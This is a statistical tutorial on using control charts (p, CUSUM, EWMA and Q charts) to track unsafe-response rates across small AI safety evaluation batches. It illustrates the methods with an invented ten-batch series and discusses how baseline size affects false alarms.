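# Control charts for tracking AI safety rates across small, varied evaluation batches

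## Safety rates, evaluation batches and the basic control chart

A control chart plots a repeated measurement in time order, with limits that mark how far the measurement should move by chance alone. A point outside the limits raises an alarm, which is a reason to look for a cause. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, date the method to 1924, when Walter Shewhart devised it for production at the American telephone company AT&T. It has since spread well beyond factories, and hospitals use it to track infection rates and patient falls, as Woodall describes in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*.

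Developers of AI models also run safety evaluations repeatedly. In a safety evaluation, an evaluator sends a model a set of prompts, and a human or automated grader marks each response as safe or unsafe, for instance according to whether the model complied with a harmful request. A *batch* is a set of prompts run and graded together, giving one count of unsafe responses out of n graded responses. The *safety rate* is the share of graded responses marked unsafe, so despite the name, a higher rate is worse.

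Suppose this week's batch has 5 unsafe responses out of 40, where earlier weeks had 2. The observed rate has risen from 5% to 12.5%, but the model may not have changed. A model with a steady 5% chance of failing on each prompt would fail on 5 or more out of 40 about 4.8% of the time, so an evaluator who runs one batch a week would see this two or three times a year from an unchanged model. A model whose rate had risen to 12.5% would also easily produce this result. One batch isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so a control chart uses the other batches as well.

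A model's results are *in control* when the underlying rate is constant and they vary only by chance. A *shift* is a lasting change in the underlying rate, as opposed to one odd batch. The *baseline period* is the early data from which a conventional chart estimates its limits. In the quality-control literature, this period is Phase I and the monitoring that follows is Phase II. Woodall stresses keeping the two apart, because Phase I is for checking whether the process was stable in the past and Phase II is for checking whether it has moved since.

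### Chance causes and assignable causes

The reasoning behind the limits comes from Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). He asks the reader to write the letter *a* several times, trying to make every copy the same. The copies still differ because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies and the hand is never quite steady, and there are more causes than anyone could list. Yet one person's *a*'s stay within a certain range and remain recognizably that person's. Likewise, a controlled quality will always vary. It is controlled if past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary in future.

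Shewhart used the term "chance causes" for the unlisted background influences on a result. When these causes form a constant system, the probability of any given result does not change over time, and investigating why one month's figure was slightly higher than another's is of little use. He used "assignable causes" for those outside the system, such as a bad delivery of material or a new machine, and held that people can find and remove them. For a language model, the randomness in how it samples words would be a chance cause. A new system prompt or further training would be an assignable cause, as would a change of grader, which changes the measured rate without changing the model.

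The practical difficulty is telling from the numbers alone which kind is at work. Shewhart gives twelve months of inspection results for two types of telephone apparatus. Each type had two bad months, with 3.0% and 2.8% of items defective. His limits flag both months for Type A and neither for Type B because the sample sizes differed. Inspectors checked about 480 items a month of Type A and only about 150 of Type B, and 3 defects in 99 items are much weaker evidence of trouble than 15 in 498. Investigators later found at least some of the causes behind the Type A alarms.

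He thought such limits had to work in practice, because statistical theory alone could not justify them. His evidence that they worked came from about thirty items of telephone plant, for which engineers traced the causes of points outside the limits. Between 1923–24 and late 1926, the measure of control rose from 68% to 84%, while the average share of defective product fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. There was no comparison group, so other improvements in the factories may account for part of the fall.

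### The p chart

The chart for a proportion is the p chart. Let p be the in-control rate and n the number of prompts in the batch. If each response fails independently with probability p, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the chart's limits lie three of these on either side of p:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the lower limit is negative, it is set to zero. Shewhart used the average sample size in the formula, which gives one pair of straight lines. The modern version, described in *P Charts*, a chapter of the manual for the statistics program NCSS, uses each sample's own size, so the limits are wider for small batches and narrower for large ones. The modern version is the better choice when evaluation batches differ much in size.

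In the opening example, where p = 5%, the upper limit for 40 prompts is 15.3%, or just over 6 unsafe responses. A batch would therefore need 7 unsafe responses to raise an alarm, and 5 (12.5%) would not be enough. With 80 prompts the limit falls to 12.3%, so 10 unsafe responses, also 12.5%, would be just above the limit. The lower limit is zero for any batch of 171 prompts or fewer, so an evaluator with batches of 40 could never get an alarm for improvement from this chart, even from a batch with no unsafe responses.

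Shewhart chose limits of three standard deviations on economic grounds. With tighter limits, people investigate more false alarms, and with wider ones they miss more real problems. He settled on three because experience suggested it was an acceptable compromise across most products. That reasoning doesn't establish three as the right number for AI safety, where missing a rise in harmful compliance may be much worse than spending an afternoon rerunning prompts.

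The true failure rate, p, is usually unknown, so the chart's user estimates it by dividing total failures in the baseline period by total items. NCSS gives an example in which inspectors test 70 pipe connections a day for leaks over 40 days. The upper limit is 21.6%, and days 32 and 33 are above it. Investigators find from the records that a new installer was being trained at the time, so they drop those two days, and the limit falls to 20.1%. Day 10, at 21.4%, is now above the limit. They look for a cause, find none, and keep day 10 in the baseline. Setting a baseline takes this kind of judgment and a fair amount of data, since limits estimated from only a few batches can be badly off.

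### Average run length

The *average run length* (ARL) is the usual measure of how often a chart raises false alarms and how fast it detects real changes. It is the mean number of plotted points until an alarm, so it should be long when the process is in control and short after a shift.

On a chart of normally distributed measurements with three-sigma limits (three standard deviations from the mean), an in-control point has a 0.00135 chance of landing above the upper limit and the same chance of landing below the lower one. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the resulting in-control ARL as 1/(2 × 0.00135), or about 370 points. At one batch a week, that means a false alarm every seven years on average.

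Run lengths vary widely around this average, though. Because each point has the same small chance of a false alarm, in-control run lengths follow a geometric distribution. Half end before about the 257th point, and nearly a quarter end within the first 100. The average also applies to a single chart, so a team that keeps fifty, one for each category of harm, should expect a false alarm on one of them about every seven or eight weeks. Woodall, writing about the same problem in hospitals, sees no apparent remedy beyond wider limits.

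### Charts that accumulate evidence

A p chart uses only the latest batch to decide whether to raise an alarm. Four batches in a row at twice the normal rate leave it silent if each one falls inside the limits, and NCSS calls the chart poor at detecting small shifts for this reason. Two other charts add up evidence over time. Both work most simply on standardized scores. If x is the number of unsafe responses in a batch, the score is

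z = (x − np)/√(np(1 − p))

which is the distance of the count from its expected value, in standard deviations. Batches of different sizes can then share one chart.

The first is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, builds it up in stages. Simply adding the scores won't do, because the sum of many chance deviations wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed. So the chart subtracts an allowance k at each step, which pulls the sum down, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative:

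Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. This version detects increases, and a mirror image detects decreases. The best k is half the shift one most wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. For a given k, h sets the false-alarm rate. With k = 0.5, Bourazas gives h = 4.095 for an in-control ARL of 370 and h = 5.071 for an ARL of 1,000.

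In his worked example, the first ten samples of five measurements each come from a stable process, and the next ten are taken after the mean has risen by a fifth of a standard deviation. None of the twenty sample means crosses the three-sigma limits. A CUSUM tuned to small shifts raises an alarm at the thirteenth sample, the third after the change. Detecting such a small shift this quickly is partly luck.

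There is also a CUSUM that uses the raw counts. Its allowance depends on the in-control rate p₀ and on the raised rate p₁ that it should detect:

k = −n ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] / ln[(p₁/(1 − p₁))/(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

For batches of 40 prompts and a doubling of the unsafe rate from 5% to 10%, k is 2.89. A batch raises the sum if it has 3 or more unsafe responses and lowers it otherwise. Because counts are whole numbers, the chart can achieve only certain average run lengths, as Bourazas warns.

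The second is the exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, from a 1959 article by S. W. Roberts. It plots a weighted average of all results so far, in which older ones count for less. With r the observed rate in a batch and λ a weight between 0 and 1,

Eₜ = λrₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = p

With λ = 0.25, the latest batch has a weight of 25%, the one before it 19% and the one before that 14%. After the first few batches the limits settle at p ± L√(λ/(2 − λ)) × √(p(1 − p)/n), where L is the multiplier that the p chart sets to 3. Setting λ = 1 discards all history and gives the ordinary Shewhart chart.

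Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compared EWMA and Shewhart charts on normal data, with limits that gave each an in-control average run length (ARL) of 500. After a shift of one standard deviation, the EWMA with λ = 0.25 took an average of 10.9 points to raise an alarm, and the Shewhart chart took 54.6. At two standard deviations, the figures were 3.6 and 7.3. At three they were nearly equal, and at four the Shewhart chart was faster, at 1.2 points against 1.7. CUSUM charts performed much like EWMAs. Lucas and Saccucci also describe a head start, which begins the average partway toward a limit because processes are often off target at the start. In their example, it brought the alarm forward from the sixth observation to the third. A newly released model could well be off target from its first batch, so a head start is clearly useful here.

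All these run lengths rest on the assumption that successive results are independent. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed for an in-control ARL of 200 has an actual ARL of 38 when each result carries over half of the previous result's deviation.

### Why evaluation batches are a short run

The formulas above assume that p is known or has been estimated from plenty of data. *Short Run Process Control* (1999), part of the documentation for the SAS statistics package, says the usual requirement is 25 to 30 samples. Chang and Ghafariasl put it at 100 to 125 individual observations, which is about the same if each sample holds four or five observations. An evaluator with one batch a week would need about six months to collect 25 batches, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

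Manufacturers met this problem in job shops, which make a few items of one product and then reset the machines for another. Each product's run ended before there was enough data to set control limits for it. By the 1990s the problem had reached larger factories too. *A review of statistical process control techniques for short run manufacturing systems* (1996) attributes the growing importance of short-run methods to shrinking lot sizes.

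The Six Sigma Handbook's *Process Control Planning for Short and Small Runs* distinguishes short runs from small runs. In a short run, an operator handles many jobs in a week or a month, each for a different product. In a small run, very few items are made, sometimes only one, as with the Hubble Space Telescope. A short run need not be small, since a canning line can produce 100,000 cans in an hour or two before it switches to another product.

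Safety evaluations tend to have few batches, few prompts in each batch, and content that changes between batches. At an unsafe response rate of 5%, a batch of 40 prompts yields two unsafe responses on average, so one more raises the observed rate to 7.5%. Evaluators also drop stale prompts and add new styles of attack, so each batch differs somewhat from the last. Factories that switched between products handled a similar problem by subtracting each product's target value from its measurements before plotting them. Corrections for prompt mix use the same idea.

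### An invented data series

The following invented series of ten batches, each with 40 prompts, can be used to compare different charts on the same numbers. Some prompts are direct harmful requests. The others are adversarial, meaning they are worded to get around the model's refusals.

| Batch | Direct prompts | Adversarial prompts | Unsafe responses | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 5.0% |
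| 2 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 6 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 7 | 16 | 24 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 16 | 24 | 6 | 15.0% |
| 10 | 16 | 24 | 5 | 12.5% |

The in-control rates of unsafe responses are 2% for direct requests and 20% for adversarial ones. At those rates, the first six batches should average 2.24 unsafe responses each, or 5.6%, and the last four should average 5.12, or 12.8%. The invented counts are close to these averages, so the rise after batch 6 comes entirely from the larger share of adversarial prompts, and the model behaves the same throughout. The first charts don't account for this change in mix. They use only the total out of 40, as an evaluator with no record of prompt types would.

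With p fixed at 5.6%, the p chart has an upper limit of 16.5%, or 6.6 unsafe responses per batch, and none of the ten batches reaches it. Four batches at the higher rate would all stay below that limit about a third of the time. The CUSUM of standardized scores, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.095, is zero after batch 6 and rises to 1.40, 2.80 and 4.88 over the next three batches, so it signals at batch 9. The EWMA, with λ = 0.25 and L = 3, has an upper limit of 9.7%. It is 8.5% after batch 8 and 10.1% after batch 9, so it also signals at batch 9.

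The nominal false-alarm rates are too low for these charts because counts this small do not follow a normal distribution. If every prompt had the same 5.6% chance of an unsafe response, 0.63% of 40-prompt batches would have 7 or more unsafe responses, which gives the p chart an in-control ARL of about 159. The CUSUM's would be about 185 rather than 370. The two charts therefore have roughly equal false-alarm rates, but only the CUSUM detects the higher counts in this invented series. The overall rate has risen, but an evaluator would be wrong to conclude from the alarm that the model had become less safe.

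## Why limits estimated from a few batches mislead

The charts of the invented series used an in-control rate of 5.6%. A real evaluator would not know this rate and would have to estimate it, for example from the first six batches. Those batches contain 13 unsafe responses out of 240, or 5.4%, which puts the p chart's upper limit at 16.2%, or 6.5 unsafe responses per batch. A later batch then needs 7 unsafe responses to raise an alarm, the same number as with the true rate.

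That is partly luck. If the evaluator ran another six batches on the same unchanged model, the total would differ by chance and the limit would move with it. Suppose every prompt has a 5.6% chance of an unsafe response. Six-batch baselines would then lead to these alarm levels and in-control average run lengths (ARLs):

| Unsafe responses in the 240 baseline prompts | Chance of such a baseline | Count that raises an alarm | In-control ARL |
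|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 7.5% | 5 or fewer | 14 or less |
| 9 to 11 | 22.8% | 6 | 44 |
| 12 to 14 | 32.8% | 7 | 159 |
| 15 to 18 | 28.6% | 8 | 676 |
| 19 or more | 8.3% | 9 or more | 3,300 or more |

Only a third of baselines give the same alarm level as the true rate would. An evaluator whose baseline contained 10 unsafe responses would get a false alarm every 44 batches on average, while one whose baseline contained 20 would go thousands of batches between false alarms. Neither could tell from the chart which kind of baseline they had.

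### One wrong limit affects every later batch

When the limits are known, a false alarm on one batch doesn't change the chance of a false alarm on the next. Estimated limits break this independence, because every later batch is compared with the same estimate. A limit that is too low stays too low until someone recalculates it, so an early false alarm is some evidence that the limit is too low and that another false alarm will follow soon. Similarly, a long run without alarms suggests that the limit is too high and that the run will continue.

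The average run length (ARL) is a poor guide to how often evaluators will see false alarms. Across all the possible baselines in the table, the chance that the next in-control batch raises an alarm is about 1.5%, which suggests one false alarm every 66 batches. But the mean run length across the same baselines is about 960. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the general reason: the ARL for any one baseline is 1 divided by its false-alarm probability, and averaging these reciprocals doesn't give the reciprocal of the average probability. A few baselines with very high limits have enormous run lengths and pull the mean up. Someone who looked only at the 960 would think the chart raises too few alarms, even though 30% of evaluators would get a false alarm at least every 44 batches.

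A longer baseline helps, but slowly. With 25 batches of 40 prompts, the low end of the usual requirement, about 15% of evaluators would still get an alarm level of 6, which has an ARL of 44.

### How much baseline data is enough

Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, tested the baseline that most writers then recommended, 20 to 30 samples of five measurements each. He simulated a baseline of normally distributed measurements, calculated three-sigma limits from it, and drew further in-control samples until one fell outside the limits. He repeated this many times for each baseline size, and did the same for charts of single measurements.

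| Baseline | Mean run length | Standard deviation of run length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 samples of 5 | 1,347 | 9,173 |
| 10 samples of 5 | 611 | 3,127 |
| 30 samples of 5 | 403 | 563 |
| 100 samples of 5 | 381 | 419 |
| 100 single values | 574 | 1,217 |
| 300 single values | 428 | 561 |
| 2,000 single values | 379 | 398 |
| Limits known | 370 | 370 |

If alarms were independent with a constant probability, the standard deviation of the run length would be just below its mean. With limits estimated from 30 samples of five, the simulated standard deviation is 563 and the mean is 403, which is a sign that the alarms are dependent. Quesenberry also calculated that a single in-control point on such a chart has a 0.378% chance of falling outside the limits, up from the nominal 0.270%. Independent alarms at the 0.378% rate would give an average run length (ARL) of about 265. The simulated ARL of 403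 is longer than both this and the nominal 370, even though each point is more likely to raise a false alarm. The simulated runs include a surplus of very short ones and a few extremely long ones.

He recommended at least 300 values for a chart of single measurements. This was a compromise, since by his own figures the chart needs around 2,000 values to behave much as it would with known limits. For samples of five, according to Jiang and Yang, he recommended roughly 100 samples.

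Even these numbers may be too low. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) argues that Quesenberry did not consider how much the false-alarm rate varies from one practitioner's baseline to another's. It says his sample sizes fall short "by a wide margin" for each practitioner to get the performance of known limits. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) measures this variation by simulating 100,000 baselines for each design. Shewhart charts with limits from five samples of five had a mean in-control ARL of 1,434, but a tenth of them had an ARL of 33 or less. With 200 samples, the middle 80% of charts still had ARLs ranging from 264 to 497.

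CUSUM and EWMA charts did worse with the five-sample baseline, since a tenth of them had an in-control ARL of 5 or less. These charts are much more sensitive than a Shewhart chart to an error in the estimated mean, as Does and colleagues note. A CUSUM is sensitive because it adds the error to its sum at every step. If the baseline puts the mean half a standard deviation too low, the error cancels an allowance of k = 0.5, and the sum no longer tends to drift back toward zero.

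*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples for a firm guarantee on false alarms, even though its CUSUM chart is meant for short production runs. For counts with excess zeros, *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) recommends at least 1,000 baseline observations and reports cases in which 5,000 were not enough. An evaluator whose model produces no unsafe responses in most batches could well have such data.

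Jiang and Yang conclude that there is no single minimum amount of data. The amount needed depends on the chart, the estimation method, the guarantee wanted, and whether the limits are corrected for estimation error. They cite a correction by Albers and Kallenberg that cut the requirement for one Shewhart chart from about 300 observations to about 40. So a correction can greatly reduce the data needed, at least when the measurements are normally distributed.

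### Small counts are a separate problem

A longer baseline doesn't fix the p chart's other weakness, its use of three-sigma limits for counts too small to follow a normal distribution. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* (2008) gives the rule that the formula for these limits is valid only if the expected count, n times p, is at least 5. For 40 prompts at 5.6%, the expected count is 2.24. At that rate, each batch would need 90 prompts to satisfy the rule.

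Even when p is known exactly, the chance of reaching the alarm level of 7 is 0.63%, nearly five times the nominal 0.135%, because the binomial distribution at this rate has a long upper tail.

SPC for Excel recommends taking limits from the binomial distribution, so that the total chance of a false alarm is at most 0.3%. That would raise the alarm level from 7 to 8, cut the false-alarm probability to 0.15%, and increase the in-control ARL from 159 to 676. An evaluator could not get an ARL of 370, because the alarm level must be a whole number. *Synthetic Phase II Shewhart-type Attributes Control Charts When Process Parameters are Estimated* (Castagliola, Wu and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about count charts in general, for which a multiplier of three does not guarantee a particular in-control ARL. *Properties and performance of the c-chart for attributes data*, which covers charts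 for the number of defects, reports false-alarm rates far from the nominal 0.27% when the average count is small, even with large amounts of reference data.

Batches of 40 have no usable lower limit, but having one would add little. Even a batch with no unsafe responses would be weak evidence of improvement, since an unchanged model produces such a batch about a tenth of the time.

### Which false-alarm rate matters

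Statisticians disagree about which in-control ARL a designer should target. The *unconditional* ARL is the mean over all the baselines one might have collected, which is about 960 in the six-batch example. The *conditional* ARL is the ARL for the baseline actually in use, so in the same example it might be 44 or 676.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, argue for the conditional figure because of how people use charts. Users typically estimate the in-control state once and keep the estimate even after an alarm, and sometimes they run several charts from it. Someone whose limits are too tight therefore gets repeated false alarms, and other users' overly wide limits do nothing to reduce them. Gandy and Kvaløy also found that correcting the unconditional ARL can make the problem worse. They studied a CUSUM with an estimated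 mean and a target ARL of 100. When they adjusted the threshold so that the average over all baselines was exactly 100, more of the individual charts had short ARLs. Long runs had inflated the average, so the correction tightened limits that were already too tight for many users.

An alternative is to guarantee a minimum conditional ARL with a stated probability, such as 90%. Does and colleagues strongly recommend this approach, which they call the exceedance probability criterion. Gandy and Kvaløy meet the criterion with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data from the data in hand. The user first estimates the in-control distribution from the baseline and treats that estimate as the truth. A computer then draws many artificial baselines of the same size from the estimated distribution. For each one, it compares the threshold a user would have chosen from that baseline with the threshold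 that would actually have given the target ARL. The user then adds a margin to the real chart's threshold, large enough to have covered the shortfall in 90% of these cases.

In the six-batch example, raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.75 would be enough, because the ARL would then be at least 159 for 92.5% of baselines, up from about 70%. For the baseline in the invented series, the alarm level would rise from 7 to 8. A single batch at a true rate of 12.8% would then have a 13% chance of raising an alarm, down from 25%. This loss of detection is plainly larger than in charts of normally distributed measurements, where Does and colleagues describe it as minimal. Collecting more data may not be a realistic alternative, though. Faraz, Woodall and Heuchenne, in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of the S2 Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, found that no realistic amount of baseline data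 gave confidence that a variance chart's ARL would be near its target.

The sharpest disagreement is over self-starting charts, which need no long baseline because they judge each new result against all earlier ones. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer found that the in-control average run length (ARL) of these charts also varies with the first few readings, though much less than it does with a conventional baseline. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, reply that this variation is irrelevant to anyone who uses the method correctly. A self-starting CUSUM requires fresh warm-up data after every restart, so each set of early readings affects only one run, and the average over many runs equals the nominal ARL. They argue that Keefe and colleagues measured a different procedure, which returns to the same early readings after every alarm.

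Lombard and Hawkins liken the criticism to a complaint about the t test, which compares the means of two groups. The test's false-positive rate is correct over repeated sampling of both groups. Holding one group's mean fixed and resampling only the other group would change that rate, but nobody considers this a defect in the test.

The argument seems right, but it depends on what the evaluator does after an alarm. If an investigation finds nothing wrong, starting afresh would mean discarding weeks of batches that it had just cleared. Many evaluators would keep those batches, and the argument would then not apply to them. It also relies on an average over many restarts, but a chart may not restart even once if the developer replaces the model after six months. Lombard and Hawkins themselves say that a fully satisfactory parametric self-starting CUSUM exists only for normal data, and counts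 of two or three unsafe responses are not normally distributed.

Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S2 control chart false alarm behavior*, rejects both the unconditional ARL and the conditional guarantee. Against the unconditional ARL, he cites published results for a variance chart whose designers had set the limits to give an unconditional in-control ARL of 370. With a baseline of only 10 samples, the chart took an average of 13.1 samples to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation, compared with 22.6 when the true variance was known. Detection was faster with the small baseline only because the correction had tightened the limits, which also caused more early false alarms. He considers the conditional guarantee too conservative and difficult to explain to the people who use the chart.

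Knoth proposes instead to fix the probability of a false alarm within the planned number of points, averaged over possible baselines. For an evaluator who plans 26 weekly batches at a known rate of 5.6%, with an alarm at 7, that probability is 15%. If the evaluator has to set the limit from six baseline batches, it rises to 23%. The unconditional ARL also rises, from 159 to about 960, which wrongly suggests that the shorter baseline makes the chart more reliable. Knoth's measure is probably the most useful of the three for planning a fixed period of evaluations, because it gives the risk over that period. It is still an average, however, and an evaluator whose baseline contained 10 unsafe responses would face a 45% chance of a false alarm in those 26 weeks.

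## Q charts: scoring each batch against all earlier ones

A Q chart is self-starting, so it needs no separate baseline period. It scores each new result against the earlier ones, then adds that result to the record. Charles Quesenberry introduced these charts in 1991, in separate papers for normally distributed measurements, binomial counts (such as unsafe responses out of n), and Poisson counts (such as defects per item).

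To get the score, called the *Q statistic*, the evaluator first calculates the probability of a result this low or lower, given the earlier results, if nothing had changed. The Q statistic is the standard normal score with that same probability below it. A probability of 0.5 becomes a score of 0, 0.975 becomes 1.96, and 0.99865 becomes 3. While the process is in control, the scores should look like draws from a standard normal distribution, whatever the original units or batch sizes, so they can all go on one chart with limits at −3 and 3.

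### Normal measurements

Let x be the r-th measurement, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the r − 1 measurements before it. The standardized difference is

t = √((r − 1)/r) × (x − m)/s

The square root is there because m is itself uncertain. The difference x − m has a variance r/(r − 1) times that of a single measurement, and the factor cancels the excess. Since s is also an estimate, t follows Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, with r − 2 degrees of freedom. If G is the cumulative probability for that distribution and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a normal score, then

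Q = Φ⁻¹(G(t)), for r = 3, 4, 5, …

Quesenberry points out in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables* (1993) that t is the statistic from the ordinary two-sample t test, with a single measurement as one of the samples. A Q chart is in effect a long series of such tests.

The t distribution makes a large difference when there are few earlier values. SAS's *Q Charts for Individual Measurements* reproduces Quesenberry's example data, which come from a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 0.02. The first three values are 14.984, 14.980 and 15.008. The third is 9.2 standard deviations above the mean of the first two, but only because those two happened to be close together. The t distribution with one degree of freedom allows for this, and Q is only 1.73. With the true mean and standard deviation, the score would be 0.40.

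A Q chart with only a few earlier measurements can hardly raise an alarm. For Q to reach 3, the third measurement would have to be 289 sample standard deviations above the mean of the first two, and the tenth would have to be 4.5 above the mean of the first nine. *Discussion*, a commentary on Q charts in the *Journal of Quality Technology*, calls the short-run problem ill-posed because, with few data, no method can match both the false-alarm rate and the detection power of a chart whose parameters are known.

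In-control Q scores are independent as well as standard normal, even though each one reuses earlier data. A Q score depends only on the relative positions of the measurements, so adding 10 to every measurement, or doubling them all, leaves it unchanged. For normal data, the relative positions of the first r − 1 values are independent of their mean and standard deviation. The next score depends on the past only through that mean and standard deviation, so it is independent of the earlier scores. One false alarm therefore doesn't make another more likely, whereas it does with estimated limits that stay fixed. The result is exact for single measurements, but Quesenberry describes the independence as approximate for means of several measurements with an unknown variance.

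The scores are independent of one another, but they still depend on the first few raw values, which is why Keefe and colleagues found that performance varied with the early readings. If the first two measurements happen to be low, the next few scores will tend to be high.

*Predictive Control Charts (PCC)* (Bourazas, Kiagias and Tsiamyrtzis, 2022) proves that the normal Q chart is identical to a Bayesian chart that predicts each new value from the earlier ones, starting from a standard prior that represents no prior knowledge. So the score does not depend on a frequentist reading of probability. The proof doesn't extend to counts.

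An evaluator shouldn't apply the normal formula to small counts of unsafe responses. In the invented series, the first two batches have the same count, so s is zero and the formula for the third score divides by zero. At batch 7 the formula gives Q = 3.20, which is an alarm. The six earlier counts (2, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 2) have a standard deviation of 0.41, but counts out of 40 at this rate typically have one of about 1.4. Because the invented counts happen to be very even, the normal chart underestimates the natural variation of the process.

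### Counts of unsafe responses

The binomial Q chart calculates how much a batch's unsafe count would vary by chance, without estimating the underlying rate. After batch 7 of the invented series, there are 280 graded responses, of which 18 are unsafe: 13 in the first 240 and 5 in the latest 40. If every response has the same chance of being unsafe, every set of 18 responses is equally likely to be the unsafe set. The number in batch 7 then varies like the number of red balls in a random handful of 40 from an urn with 18 red balls and 262 white ones. A higher underlying rate would probably have produced more unsafe responses in total, but once the total is known, the rate doesn't affect how many of them are in batch 7.

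The algebra shows the rate p cancelling. Suppose there are N earlier responses and n new ones, with S unsafe in total and x of them in the new batch. The probability of this particular split is

C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ × C(N, S − x) pˢ⁻ˣ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ˢ⁺ˣ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the raised s and ᴺ stand for S and N. The powers of p multiply to p to the power S, and those of 1 − p to the power N + n − S, for every value of x. The probability of S unsafe responses in all N + n contains the same powers. Dividing by it leaves

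P(X = x) = C(n, x) × C(N, S − x) / C(N + n, S)

To get the Q statistic, the evaluator adds up the hypergeometric probabilities of every count from zero to the observed count and converts the sum to a normal score.

For batch 7, n = 40, N = 240 and S = 18, so the expected count is 18 × 40/280, or 2.6. The probability of exactly 5 unsafe responses is 0.067, and the probability of 5 or fewer is 0.971, which gives Q = 1.89, high but well below 3. It would have taken 8 unsafe responses to trigger an alarm, with a score of 3.14, compared with 7 on a p chart with limits from the same six batches. A batch with no unsafe responses would have scored −1.13, so at this batch size the Q chart is no better than the p chart at flagging an improvement.

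Batches of different sizes need no special treatment because n and N are already in the formula. If batch 7 had contained 10 unsafe responses out of 80, the rate would still have been 12.5%, but the score would have been 2.26 because the larger batch is stronger evidence.

Fisher's exact test uses this calculation to compare two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. Here the groups are batch 7, with 5 unsafe and 35 safe responses, and the earlier batches, with 13 unsafe and 227 safe. *Model-free causal inference of binary experimental data* (2017) uses the same distribution for randomized experiments and notes that the literature on Fisher's test defines a two-sided p-value in several competing ways. A Q chart avoids that choice because it uses the cumulative probability, which is near 1 for high counts and near 0 for low ones.

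The one-sided Fisher test and the Q score give different probabilities for batch 7. Fisher's p-value for an increase is 9.6%, the chance of 5 or more unsafe responses. A Q score of 1.89 has 2.9% of the normal distribution above it, which is the chance of 6 or more.

### Whole-number counts and the mid-p value

The gap arises because the cumulative probability includes the whole probability of the observed count, which pushes every score upward. Continuous measurements don't have this problem, because any exact value has probability zero. The effect is clearest in batch 2 of the invented series, which has 2 unsafe responses, the same as batch 1. There is no sign of a change in either direction, but the probability of 2 or fewer is 0.69, which gives a score of 0.50.

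This happens in later comparisons too. Given 18 unsafe responses in the first seven batches, the in-control score for batch 7 has a mean of about 0.35 and is positive 76% of the time. False alarms are also more frequent than intended. With the same total, 7 or more unsafe responses in batch 7 would raise an alarm, and the chance of that is 0.69%, about five times the nominal 0.135%.

Bourazas and colleagues found this problem in simulations of 30 batches of 20 trials, with a failure rate of 10%. They designed the charts to have a 5% chance of any false alarm over the 30 batches, but the binomial Q chart's false alarm rate became "unacceptably high". They attribute this to the way the chart estimates the cumulative probability when the failure rate is near zero, and say the problem gets worse as the failure rate approaches zero. The chart includes the whole probability of the observed count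 in that estimate, which probably explains much of the problem.

One fix is to subtract a random part of that probability. The evaluator draws a number U between 0 and 1 and uses P(X ≤ x) − U × P(X = x). *Higher criticism for rare and weak non-proportional hazard deviations in survival analysis* (2023) makes the equivalent correction to a hypergeometric test as a step in a proof. With this correction, the in-control scores are exactly standard normal and exactly independent. But the score for batch 7 could be anything from 1.31 to 1.89, depending on U. Two evaluators with identical data would draw different charts, and near a limit one might get an alarm that the other did not. This is acceptable in a proof but would be hard to defend to a team deciding whether to delay a release.

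The *mid-p value* fixes U at one half. For batch 7 the probability falls from 0.971 to 0.938 and the score from 1.89 to 1.54. Batch 2 now scores exactly 0. The scores are reproducible and nearly centred. Given the same total of 18 unsafe responses, the in-control mean for batch 7 is about 0.01 and the standard deviation about 0.95. An alarm would require at least 8 of the 18 to be in batch 7, which has a 0.13% chance. However, none of these properties is guaranteed. The false-alarm probability still jumps as the total changes, and would be 0.08% with 21 unsafe responses in all. Some detection is also lost, since after the 13 unsafe responses in the invented baseline, batch 7 would need 9 to raise an alarm instead of 8. The mid-p value is still the most sensible default for evaluation batches.

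These are the scores for the whole invented series:

| Batch | Unsafe out of 40 | Earlier batches | Plain Q | Mid-p Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 of 80 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 of 120 | 0.26 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 of 160 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 2 | 11 of 200 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 5 | 13 of 240 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
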